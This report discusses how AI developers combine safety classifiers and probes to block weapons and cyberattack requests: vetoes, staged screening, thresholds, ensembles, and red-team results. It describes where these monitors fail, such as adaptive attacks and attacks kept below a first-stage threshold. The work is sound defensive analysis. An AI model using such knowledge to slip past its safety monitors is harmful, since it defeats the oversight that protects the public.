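Safety classifiers already have a veto over replies, because the system stops any reply that a classifier flags, however useful the rest of it would have been. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons and for cyberattacks also make separate decisions, so a low score for one kind of harm can't offset a high score for the other. Results from spam filters and rubric rewards suggest that this separation helps, but the developers don't report comparing it with a single pooled score.

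Developers also use combinations to decide what to examine more closely or block. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI that first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a classifier that uses more compute examines it, so the system doesn't refuse a conversation just for being about biology.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model's safeguards blocked requests to look for security flaws in software. Opus 5's safeguards allow these requests when the user supplies source code but still block them when the user supplies only a compiled program, which attackers are more likely to have. Anthropic reports far fewer blocks on defensive work and nearly the same coverage of harmful requests.

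This shows how much the choice of conditions matters. It doesn't show that an explicit veto would work better than a learned score, because Anthropic trains the classifier on examples instead of writing the rule into a formula. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the card, notes that the share of tasks on one benchmark that triggered the safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5%.

Some legitimate security work still looks like an attack, so Anthropic lets defenders apply for an exemption from some of the blocks. The exemption is favourable evidence that an attacker can't add by writing more text, like a place on Habeas's list of approved senders. In both cases, someone who has been approved could still misuse the access.

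### Can context count in only one direction?

One-way scoring gives a useful guarantee against additions to malware, but innocent context often makes a request to an AI system acceptable. A question about how a past data breach worked may come from a student, and a request to find flaws in a program may come from its author.

Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Their preferred probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones and 11.5% of the longer conversations, compared with 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. These rates would probably be higher if innocent context could not lower the score.

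Context can also reveal harm. Anthropic's exchange classifier refused less live traffic than the separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query. A rule that ignored favourable context would make this design less useful. None of these developers tested a fully monotone safety classifier, so the drawbacks seen in malware detection are only a guide.

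Taking the maximum of a probe's scores over all positions guarantees that text added at the end can't lower the result, because the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. Text placed before a harmful passage can still change the activations inside it. The guarantee therefore meets the conditions that Gimenez and colleagues set out for malware detectors, but only for additions at the end. It doesn't extend to a separate classifier that gives one verdict on the whole text.

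### Thresholds when attacks are rare

Base rates matter here, as they do for spam filters. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the final Anthropic design would flag 500 of every million exchanges. If 10 of the million were real attacks and the system caught them all, only 2% of its flags would be correct. Doubling the flag rate would then add 500 refusals, all of harmless exchanges, because the system had already caught every attack.

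The true share of attacks in live traffic is unknown, but developers assume it is very low. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to the error rate on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the error rate on harmless security questions. These weights lead to high thresholds, so attackers need to lower their scores by less to avoid detection.

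Staged screening makes a low first threshold practical because a mistaken flag leads to extra computation instead of a refusal. Anthropic's probe passes on about 55,000 of every million exchanges, over a hundred times as many as the system finally refuses. Spam filters similarly used a middle band of uncertain messages, but having a person check 55,000 exchanges would be impractical. Developers have tested this approach directly on safety classifiers, and it considerably reduces the computation needed, but it doesn't protect against an attack that stays below the first threshold.

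Reducing both missed attacks and unnecessary refusals requires a better score, more context or a better-trained model. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra improves on an earlier model in both respects, but this claim is about the model's own responses, so it isn't evidence about thresholds.

### Ensembles that share their training data

Experiments with reward models showed that an ensemble helps little when its members make the same mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues checked for shared mistakes by measuring how similarly their detectors ranked about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attempts to break the safeguards. The rankings from the probe and a separate classifier were less similar than those from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, even though that pair required more compute.

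The probe and the classifiers learned from similar data, so their training data can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the probe uses the activations of the model under attack, while the separate classifiers process only the text. For the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues studied, separate pretraining provided this kind of difference between models.

The detectors may still share some errors. In these experiments, the probe learned from another Anthropic classifier's scores, so it could have picked up mistakes in them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also chose each combination's weights using the same attacks they tested it on, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. This matters little for the combination of the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

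Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that using two stages sometimes worked slightly better than using the strongest classifier alone, because the low-compute detector removed some of its false positives. But they don't assume that the improvement would hold if someone attacked the first stage. An attacker who searches for inputs that fool both detectors can succeed even if the detectors make different mistakes on attacks written for another system.

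### Why stored attacks aren't enough

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Stored attacks are ones that worked against an earlier system, so a new defence can stop them just by being different from that system. SpamAssassin's developers had the opposite problem when they tested a defence on mail from before an attack became common. In both cases, the test data don't show how adversaries will respond to the new defence.

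Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that the people who wrote their test attacks were targeting other models and didn't know about the probes. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Even on a fixed set of automatically disguised requests, their preferred probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

Anthropic tested its complete systems more thoroughly. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final design for blocking weapons requests, and could earn up to $35,000. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no attack that got answers to all eight questions in the required detail.

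This is good evidence that breaking the system takes considerable effort, but not that the final design is more robust than the one before it. At the rate for the exchange classifier alone, testers would find about 1.75 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, so finding only one could easily be chance. The evidence for judging replies in context is stronger. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three designs that do so, less than half the rate for the older design. This comparison is also imperfect, because the protected models, some of the questions and the testers' rewards changed too.

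The result also depends on who does the testing. In the paid programme, nobody found an attack that worked on every question against the design with two exchange classifiers. Experts outside the programme found one, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 with an automated attacker, a language model without safety training. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, is told when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal. In the card, Anthropic describes the success rate as very low and similar to that of an earlier model with nearly the same safeguards.

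Outside companies also tested an earlier version of Opus 5. One spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Another spent about 16 hours and completed none, but a test that short gives little evidence about attacks that take longer to develop, such as the one that took 30 hours in the weapons tests. A third company's automated attacker failed after 150 attempts per task.

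Tests of complete systems can also reveal faults unrelated to how a classifier combines its signals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let through attacks that even a perfect classifier wouldn't have stopped. But these tests can't show how much each part of a system contributes. The benefits of smoothing the scores and of combining a probe with a classifier were measured on stored attacks. To find out whether those benefits last, developers would have to change one part at a time and let attackers adapt to each version.
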